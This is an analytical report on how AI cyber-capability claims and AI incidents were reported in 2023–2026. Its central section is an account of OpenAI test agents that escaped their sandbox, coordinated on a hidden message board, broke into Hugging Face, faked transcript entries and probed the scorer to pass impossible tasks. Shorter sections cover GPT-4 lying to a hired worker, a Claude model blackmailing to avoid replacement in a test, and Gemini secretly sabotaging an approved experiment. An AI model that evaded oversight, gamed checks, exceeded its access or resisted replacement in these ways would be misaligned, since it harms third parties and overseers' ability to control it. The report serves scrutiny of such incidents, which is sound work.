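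The test still had large gaps. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network, although it had automatic protection. One important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's setup also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

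These results are more relevant to OpenAI's claims than to Anthropic's, because AISI did not run Mythos on this range. According to *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026), OpenAI's "Critical" rating applies to a model that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-defended systems". AISI regarded its result as support for the rating, but success on one simulated network without human defenders does not meet that definition. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the most difficult category. Unlike Irregular, AISI sells nothing, but it depends on developers for models with the safeguards removed.

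### Counting the flaws

Attacks on simulated networks cannot show whether Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws in software that people use. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software vulnerabilities, has been checking this claim since April. That month he found only 40 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic's researchers, and only one of them was explicitly attributed to Glasswing.

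In May Anthropic began publishing a dashboard with totals and a ledger of individual software flaws it has found. Most entries consist of a hash, a code that is computed from a document and changes if the document is altered. Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw once the software's maintainers have had time to repair it, and anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the details match the original entry. The hashes prevent Anthropic from rewriting a finding without detection, but they do not prove that the flaw is real.

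VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by 2 November Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and had marked only 217 as fixed. Garrity called the figures damning and had wondered whether the launch was "an overhyped marketing campaign". The numbers are accurate, but Anthropic publishes a higher count of fixes elsewhere on its site. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, points out that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws as patched, including the 217 in its ledger.

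| Date in 2026 | Candidate flaws | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May to early June | 23,019 | 97 | 27 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 | 217 |

Garrity wrote that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September, but the dashboard showed an increase of 208. Garrity had noted the gap between the two counts in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

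The choice of total affects the patch rate even more. No person has checked most of the 37,966 candidates, and maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers by November, of which 12% had been patched according to the dashboard and 4% according to the ledger. VulnCheck's 217 fixes are 0.6% of all the candidates. Many of the reports were probably recent too, since the ledger listed only about 2,300 reported flaws in early September.

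News coverage of the review added a mistake in Anthropic's favour. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) described 5,276 ledger entries as validated, real vulnerabilities, but that figure is only the number left after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries. Anthropic warns that the 3,225 findings it sent directly to maintainers may include false positives.

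Some of Anthropic's own figures also present the model too favorably. The company reports that 94.2% of findings were real, but this covers only the 6,376 findings, about 17% of the candidates, that outside security firms engaged by Anthropic had reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate also includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

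Results can be much worse without that review. Anthropic sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl. Of the 34 that Garrity counted as published, Stenberg's project rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had not yet decided on nine. Specialists have searched curl for flaws for decades, so it is a harder test than most software.

Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. According to May figures in eWeek, reviewers agreed with 1,094 (62%) of the 1,752 high or critical ratings they had examined. If that rate held for all 6,202 flaws that Anthropic then rated high or critical, about 3,900 would deserve the rating. The claim of "thousands" was therefore probably true, but six weeks after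 the launch reviewers had confirmed only about 1,100.

Garrity's last argument is that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless. Private reporting is meant to get flaws repaired before attackers learn of them, so a successful programme would also produce a low number.

VulnCheck sells a competing source of information, and KIberblick runs a small flaw-finding service. Neither could count the flaws that Glasswing's partners found and quietly repaired in their own products. Davison, relying on Anthropic's description, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June.

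### How much of the marketing charge survives

Anthropic's central claim about Mythos Preview was true, although the company had a commercial reason to make it and has been accused of inventing the danger. Within weeks of the announcement, a government tester watched the model take over a simulated company network, and maintainers have since patched hundreds of the flaws that Claude models found.

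The charge of exaggeration is partly justified. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview with large round numbers and almost nothing that outsiders could check, and it still gives most prominence to unreviewed candidates in its totals. Other people made most of the wilder claims, such as the one about almost any computer on Earth.

We cannot tell from the tests why Anthropic restricted the model. The restriction gave the first defenders a head start and also made the model more desirable. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October the company had merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers of access. Wider access is consistent with either motive, since a company might widen it because defences had improved or because it had used scarcity to build demand.

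The GTG-1002 report remains much harder to assess than the claims about Mythos. The 2026 tests make it more plausible that an AI agent did most of the work, but they used later models, so they cannot confirm what happened in September 2025. A victim could confirm it from its own logs, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

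## One incident in successive accounts: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

Few AI incidents have accounts from the victim, the developer and outside investigators. The break-in at Hugging Face has all three, published over six weeks in the summer of 2026. The accounts disagree on some important points, and OpenAI's version changed over time.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of them got onto the internet, found a way to leave messages for one another, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The best evidence of the agents' aims is their written reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts, so "wanted" and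 "believed" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote.

### An unidentified intruder

Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, three days after cutting off the AI intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had informed law enforcement.

Hugging Face did not know who was responsible or which model they had used. It guessed that the model was either a commercial one that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or an unrestricted one that anyone could download. Both guesses were wrong, because the models belonged to a developer that had turned off some of their safeguards for a test.

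Hugging Face's notice also described the attack's size in two ways, citing "tens of thousands of automated actions" and a full log of more than 17,000 events in the same sentence. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) used the larger description, but when Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack, it recovered about 17,600 actions.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, and advised other defenders to keep such a model ready. Hugging Face hosts downloadable models, so this advice suited its business. But the advice also followed from its experience with the attack, and the company added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

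### OpenAI's admission and first revisions

OpenAI (2026) admitted its role on 21 July under the headline "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The headline omitted that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, but the text attributed the break-in to a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model".

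Directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but it did not say when. On 24 July, Stimson's *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (2026) relayed a Reuters report suggesting that OpenAI had been much less attentive than this account implied. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), OpenAI responded that Reuters had made errors but did not elaborate.

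The dates in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August support Reuters on the main point. Hugging Face stopped the attack on 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems, but nobody yet connected them with Hugging Face. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI had indeed discovered a problem internally, but needed Hugging Face's help to learn what its agents had done there.

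Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, and Schneier (2026) reproduced its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. By that date Hugging Face had recovered some of the intruder's logs from an outside server that the intruder had used as a base. The company could now report that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. It wrote of "the agent" in the singular, but Wijk and colleagues later counted about 700. Hundreds of agents working through a shared base could easily look like one intruder to the victim.

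Other companies retold the story for their own purposes. The security vendor Elastic matched each stage of the attack to detection rules in its products. JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited inside OpenAI, published a post announcing the resulting repairs as a "collaboration" with OpenAI. Willison (2026) cites the post in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*.

On 28 July OpenAI updated its original post to describe the "pre-release model" as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. It also said that no model "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement was accurate but narrow, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part but was already on sale. In August OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to an internal service on 19 July. The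 July statement remained true because it covered only the attack on Hugging Face.

### What happened to Modal

The 28 July updates also revealed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Reuters identified one as Modal, a New York company that rents out computing power. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that the agent had compromised a Modal customer, who had left a system open to anyone on the internet, but said that Modal's own platform had not been compromised.

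Reuters put this distinction in its headline. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, quoted Bubna's denial, though the headline suggested the opposite. The News International's *OpenAI AI agent escape extended to Modal Labs, report reveals* (2026) opened by reporting that the agents had breached "a second technology company" and named Modal as the affected firm, although its subheading mentioned a Modal customer. A day later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) described the target as a customer account.

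The difference matters because a breach of Modal's platform could have exposed many customers, while a badly protected system exposes the customer who runs it. Modal had an obvious interest in drawing this distinction. OpenAI and the outside investigators later described the event the same way, but OpenAI cited Modal's own statement, so OpenAI's agreement is not fully independent.

OpenAI's first description of these accounts understated what had happened. On 28 July it wrote that the models had used credentials that were already publicly exposed. By 26 August it acknowledged that an agent had exploited the Modal customer's application, taken control of it and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the press, however, had overstated what happened to Modal itself.

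### The Black Hat talk and the August reports

On 5 August OpenAI gave a talk about the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. The company first disclosed the agents' secret message board there, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues add that the speakers traced such message boards to training runs in May and said the agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

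The talk also explained how OpenAI learned of its role. OpenAI and Hugging Face had been investigating the same intruder. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, singled out the moment when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

Three more accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a blog post summarising it. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page account by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. The table compares the written accounts.

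| Account | Who, and which models | When OpenAI knew | How many agents | How far it spread | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Unknown attacker and model | Not stated | Not stated | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 21 July | GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model" | No date | Not stated | OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face | To obtain test solutions |
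| Hugging Face's summary, 27 July, in Schneier | An OpenAI agent | Not stated | One | Internal systems, five customer datasets and an outside server | To steal test solutions |
| OpenAI, 28 July | The unreleased model was a research prototype | Not stated | Not stated | Also four accounts on other services | No change |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Mainly the prototype, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 July | A "collective" | 41 Hugging Face servers, four private code repositories, outside accounts and OpenAI's own systems | To find solutions; the blog post adds the scoring |
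| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | About 95% the prototype and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | Outside their remit | About 1,200 on the message board, 700 in the attack | Outside their remit | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked |

Most of the changes added detail that an early account could not have contained. Two changes, the explanation of the agents' motive and the history of warning signs, altered what the incident meant.

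### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

In each ExploitGym task, an agent tries to capture a "flag", as in Anthropic's tests, by exploiting a particular weakness in a piece of software. In July almost everyone explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. On 21 July, a day after discovering its role, OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were fixed on finding a solution. Hugging Face gave the same explanation in its timeline but presented it as an inference. Fortune (2026) wrote on 29 July that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass the test.

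Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' reasoning and about 70,000 of their messages and files. They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the automated scorer.

Their explanation begins with tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

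Within hours of setting up the board, and days before they broke into Hugging Face, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the test's published description and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and would fail them if they had not obtained it legitimately.

The agents then looked for ways to make a false success look real. Some thought Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, with clues to how the scorer worked, and their search for those records led to the attack. An agent with an impossible task had little to gain from an answer key, since it already had the flag and no legitimate solution existed.

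The agents could have submitted their flags without any of this effort, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they expected.

The agents did not all have the same aim, and the word "primarily" allows that some were looking for solutions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's blog post of 26 August, describes an agent that searched the Modal customer's system to see whether an earlier run had solved its task.

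OpenAI's two publications that day differ in emphasis. In the technical report, the company still wrote that the models had tried to find or steal solutions from Hugging Face. In the blog post, it called looking up solutions "a primary driver" but also explained that most agents already had the correct flag, and that many kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer. The simpler version lasted longer in the press. On 27 August, *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* (Small, 2026) reported that the models were trying to cheat by searching for answers online.

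How to prevent a repeat depends on the agents' motive. If the agents had wanted answers, a developer could hide the answers better. Agents that study the scorer to fake a pass are a harder problem, because they also have a reason to tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 (about 7%) of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. All the cases they found were small trials, and the agents wrote about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people.

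OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they did not address the discrepancy.

Later evidence also undercut Fortune's July explanation that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". In August OpenAI published the reasoning of an agent that called its own attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. OpenAI's blog post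 quotes several agents that refused, so a reader of the post alone might think refusal was more common than it was.

### The warning signs before July

In its July accounts, OpenAI began the story with the test that led to the break-in. By 26 August it had traced the problem back much further:

- In mid-May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal service.
- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet in ways OpenAI had not intended. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting disallowed internet access.
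- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service. Staff investigating the next day found that somebody had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By the following day, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

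These events make the break-in look much less surprising. In July, OpenAI had called it "unprecedented" and described the test environment as highly isolated. The technical report showed that agents had already escaped that isolation and that some staff had known. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated this as the report's main news.

OpenAI said the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had identified a message board in the same kind of test eight days earlier, so the company evidently had the information, but it did not reach those leaders.

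OpenAI also described its own conduct differently in two documents published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post that they "should have", which admits fault. The difference may be an accident of drafting, or it may reflect legal caution. OpenAI's outside lawyers had taken part in the response, and Schneier had already asked publicly why nobody was charging the company under America's main anti-hacking law.

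Some of the July omissions have an innocent explanation. OpenAI went public a day after learning of its role, too soon to reconstruct two months of activity from millions of records. That timing does not fully explain why OpenAI left out the June alarm and the July outage, since its staff had handled both within the previous month. The updates of 28 July also omitted them.

OpenAI claimed in August that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI tuned those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they should do well on it. An alert would also have achieved little if staff had responded as they did in June, when a tool raised the alarm two weeks before the break-in and the run continued.

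The account kept changing after August. On 16 September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that outside researchers had found OpenAI agents hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site as early as May. OpenAI had already mentioned in its technical report that agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials that month. It added that it had no evidence of a connection with the July incident, because the activity came from an unrelated research workload. That may be correct forensically, but someone judging whether OpenAI should have expected the July attack would want to know that the company's agents had misused accounts on the same website weeks earlier.

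### The terms of the outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. During the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and in mid-August OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for contact with the message board. To test the new set, they took 100 random messages and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

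OpenAI chose the period that the investigators agreed to examine. It began on 26 June, although Fortune reported that it covered only 7 to 13 July. Almost every transcript the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because agents first gained administrator control of the internal service that day, but checking this was outside the investigators' remit. The period excluded the training runs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

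The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. A yes helps OpenAI, because its customers do not normally give its models impossible hacking tasks. The question was still reasonable, and the investigators found that those tasks did push agents towards cheating.

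METR had also proposed asking whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement excluded these questions, along with OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The outside report therefore provides almost no check on OpenAI's account of the warning signs.

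OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report to the company had contained more than 100. It also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. The report states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, which led to changes in its structure, emphasis and tone.

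METR took no payment, but it accepted free computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. The credits went toward the investigation, so they were not an ordinary fee. However, the investigators could examine OpenAI's records only with resources that OpenAI provided.

Most of that computing power ran GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read. About 5% of the attacking agents had run the same model. The analyst agents produced more than a thousand pages, which the investigators could only partly check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

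The analyst's summaries could also be too generous to the agents under investigation. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking label, and the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues warn that such summaries may have made the attackers seem more innocent than they were, or more impressive and better coordinated. They found no case of the model lying to them but doubted they would have noticed one.

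METR acknowledges in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction.

The authors nevertheless stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They stress that OpenAI brought them in while its investigation was still under way, answered their questions and supplied more data when they asked. This is a good reason to think they saw most of the relevant evidence. It does less to address the worry about drafting, since a company can share data freely and still benefit from gentle wording.

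This admission does not remove the bias, but it shows where to look for it. The report's praise for OpenAI, including the remark that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", deserves less trust than its main factual findings. The investigators contradicted the motive OpenAI had given in July, and they reported successful tampering that OpenAI had played down in its technical report. Investigators trying to please the company would probably have avoided both.

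Agreement between the outside report and OpenAI's August accounts is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both rely on OpenAI's records and OpenAI acknowledged that the outside investigation had informed its own report. The investigators' reading of the transcripts is still the best available evidence of the agents' motives, though it depends heavily on an AI model's summaries. The agreed terms did not allow the investigators to judge how OpenAI handled the June alarm, so the lack of criticism in their report does not imply approval.

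## How the press reports model tests and incidents

In July 2026 the press reported that the Hugging Face break-in was an attempt to steal test answers. OpenAI and Hugging Face had supplied that motive, and investigators later corrected it. Reporters depend even more on the developer when they cover a model test, because there is usually no victim with its own logs. They work from the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Two tests from system cards became famous, one in 2023 and one in 2025, and public accounts of both left out conditions that changed what the results meant.

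### GPT-4 and the hired worker

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described tests by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that had checked whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources by itself. OpenAI illustrated these tests with a five-line example. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should make up an excuse and claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker then provided the results.

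The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later released a redacted transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows how much of the work people did. The researchers instructed the model to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a fake name (Mary Brown) and a debit card with $250 on it. The model could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and described each page to it in text.

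The worker opened the account without asking who the customer was. Logging in required another CAPTCHA, which the model planned to delegate to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot of one puzzle and, when a second appeared, went back for more help. The worker asked about robots only after that second request. The model got its answer, left a five-star review and added a 10% tip, but the CAPTCHA had expired by then and the model never got into the account.

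| Step | Who did it | In OpenAI's example? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to hire a person | Researchers | No, though OpenAI listed hiring people among the tasks ARC tested |
| Operate the browser | A researcher, on the model's commands | No |
| Write the messages to the worker | The model | Yes |
| Think of sending the worker the login CAPTCHA | A researcher | No |
| Invent the vision impairment | The model | Yes |
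| Log in to 2Captcha | Nobody | No |

This comparison supports the claim that the model lied, but not the impression that it devised and carried out the whole scheme. Nobody in the transcript suggests the lie, although ARC withheld the exact wording of its prompts, and giving the model a woman's name may have encouraged it to pose as a person.

OpenAI reported that ARC had found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating itself, and noted in a footnote that the system card's examples were cherry-picked. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* included the replication finding and cautioned that some details were unclear. Other outlets were less careful. Futurism called the episode "a terrifying example of an algorithm being able to escape human control", in a passage reproduced in *No, I’m not a robot*. Business Insider (2023) described ARC, the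 outside tester, as belonging to OpenAI. The Spectator Australia wrote that the chatbot had lied "to protect itself", when it had lied to complete a task researchers had set.

Journalists writing in the first days could not have known about the simulated browser or the hint, but later writers could have. METR, as ARC's testing team is now called, dates its update on the tests to 17 March, three days after the release. But ARC did not make the human help easy to find. According to thinkingaides, in *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, the model navigated to the TaskRabbit website in the main text of ARC's account, and readers learned that a researcher had simulated the browsing only if they hovered over a note. The same blog quotes a book by the journalist Gary Rivlin that still told the short version, and a TIME article that mentioned the hint. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a research paper, included the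 "heavy human scaffolding" in its account more than three years after the test.

The short version also entered the AI Incident Database, as *Incident 498*. The entry lists the TaskRabbit worker as a harmed party, which is defensible because the model deceived a real person. But the database also files the case under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", although the goal came from the researchers.

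### Claude Opus 4 and the 84% figure

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic disclosed more of the test conditions than OpenAI had. Emails at the fictional company told the model that it would be replaced and implied that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model's instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic had deliberately left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

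Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one version of this scenario, in which the emails described the replacement as more capable but sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. Anthropic had set out to elicit blackmail, so the 84% figure does not measure how likely the model is to blackmail anyone in ordinary use, where Anthropic found no such tendency.

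Several news outlets kept these conditions in their articles but dropped them from their headlines. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* and Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try to Shut It Down* both explained the two options in their text. Entrepreneur's headline also put the reader in the place of a fictional engineer. The Decoder correctly reported a rate of 84% of "test runs", but wrote in its headline that the model had "blackmailed an engineer". People who share an article often pass on little more than the headline, so the conditions may reach only those who open it.

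Fortune included the two options and the prompt about long-term consequences. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) understated the result by reporting that the model had attempted blackmail "on multiple occasions" when it had done so in most runs.

The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* combined the 84% blackmail figure with a finding by Apollo Research, an outside tester, that the model engaged in strategic deception more than any other it had studied. Apollo had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, so the headline applied the finding to a released model that Apollo had not tested. Anthropic attributed the result largely to the early version's excessive obedience to harmful instructions, which it said it had since corrected. But Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the finished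 model, so readers had to rely on the company's belief that it behaved better.

This kind of coverage can hurt the companies that publish most. In *Claude 4 You*, thezvi quotes David Manheim, who compares the situation to one in which only one carmaker keeps a public count of the people its cars hurt. That carmaker would look "monstrously unsafe". A month after the system card, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. By then, many readers had already heard about the blackmail as a fault in Claude.

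Later coverage made the fictional setting even less clear. That second scenario featured a fictional executive named Kyle. A year later, The Next Web (2026) considered the matter "from Kyle's point of view" and concluded that for him "the cost is the same" whatever the model's motives. The headline of heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* presented the article as an explanation of why Claude had "blackmailed software developers".

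Anthropic simplified its own explanation too. In a post on X reported by heise online, it said the original cause was "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the behaviour mainly to gaps in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations without tool use. When the model had tools and faced an unfamiliar dilemma, it apparently relied on what it had learned from earlier text, including science fiction. The two explanations are compatible, but the one on X omits the gaps in Anthropic's training.

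### What newer models do

Every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail test, according to The Next Web. Kutasov and colleagues give reasons to be cautious about some of those scores. Anthropic trained two models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, a later model without that training. Training an older model on 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered its average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

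Other kinds of misconduct still turn up when researchers look for them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed current models in new fictional workplaces. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objected to an experiment that its colleagues had approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in one, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs in total. Several of those ten interfered but told the team.

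A newspaper could truthfully report from this that Gemini sabotages research in 55% of tests, but that figure would have the same problem as the 84%. Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario against a few models, including Gemini, until it produced striking failures, and they warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models. By their statistical method, a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 16%. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic, a competitor of Google, but they published the transcripts, so anyone, including Google, can check their reading.

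### The charge that researchers over-read their tests

Some specialists think the exaggeration begins with the researchers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The excited ape researchers had collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

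Summerfield and colleagues argue that many AI tests elicit their results through similar prompts. Researchers give a model two conflicting goals, make one of them sinister, and report the model's wavering as a sign of danger. The same wavering would not cause alarm if the instructions had recommended one dessert and a later message had praised another. Some studies also overcount bad behavior. In a study of cheating at chess, researchers counted models' unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though they could just as easily have been bad moves.

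The critics correctly pointed out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for GPT-4. They also said that no transcript was public, so a researcher might have encouraged GPT-4 to lie. But ARC's transcript was available, and it contains no such encouragement.

Researchers who run these tests can answer that a single example proves a behaviour is possible, which is what someone guarding against the worst case needs to know. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal a risk, but reply that one occurrence may be a fluke and is weak evidence of how likely the behaviour is. Both points hold for the TaskRabbit lie, which is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a cover story but almost no evidence of how often it would.

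A second reply is that models improve every few months, so a study with every possible control may arrive too late to matter. The critics accept much of this but think the field has put too much weight on speed.

The hardest objection for critics of contrived test scenarios is that harm matters whether a model schemes or merely follows a badly written instruction. They answer that people can tell an obedient model what to do. That answer is less reassuring now than it was in 2025, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The case shows that harmful behaviour also occurs outside contrived scenarios, but the rates measured in those scenarios are still not estimates of how often it occurs elsewhere.

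### Exaggeration at the source

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who oversaw AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator when the operator forbade a strike. After training that penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to reach it. The society's online summary described the episode as a simulated test, under a heading that asked whether Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, had arrived.

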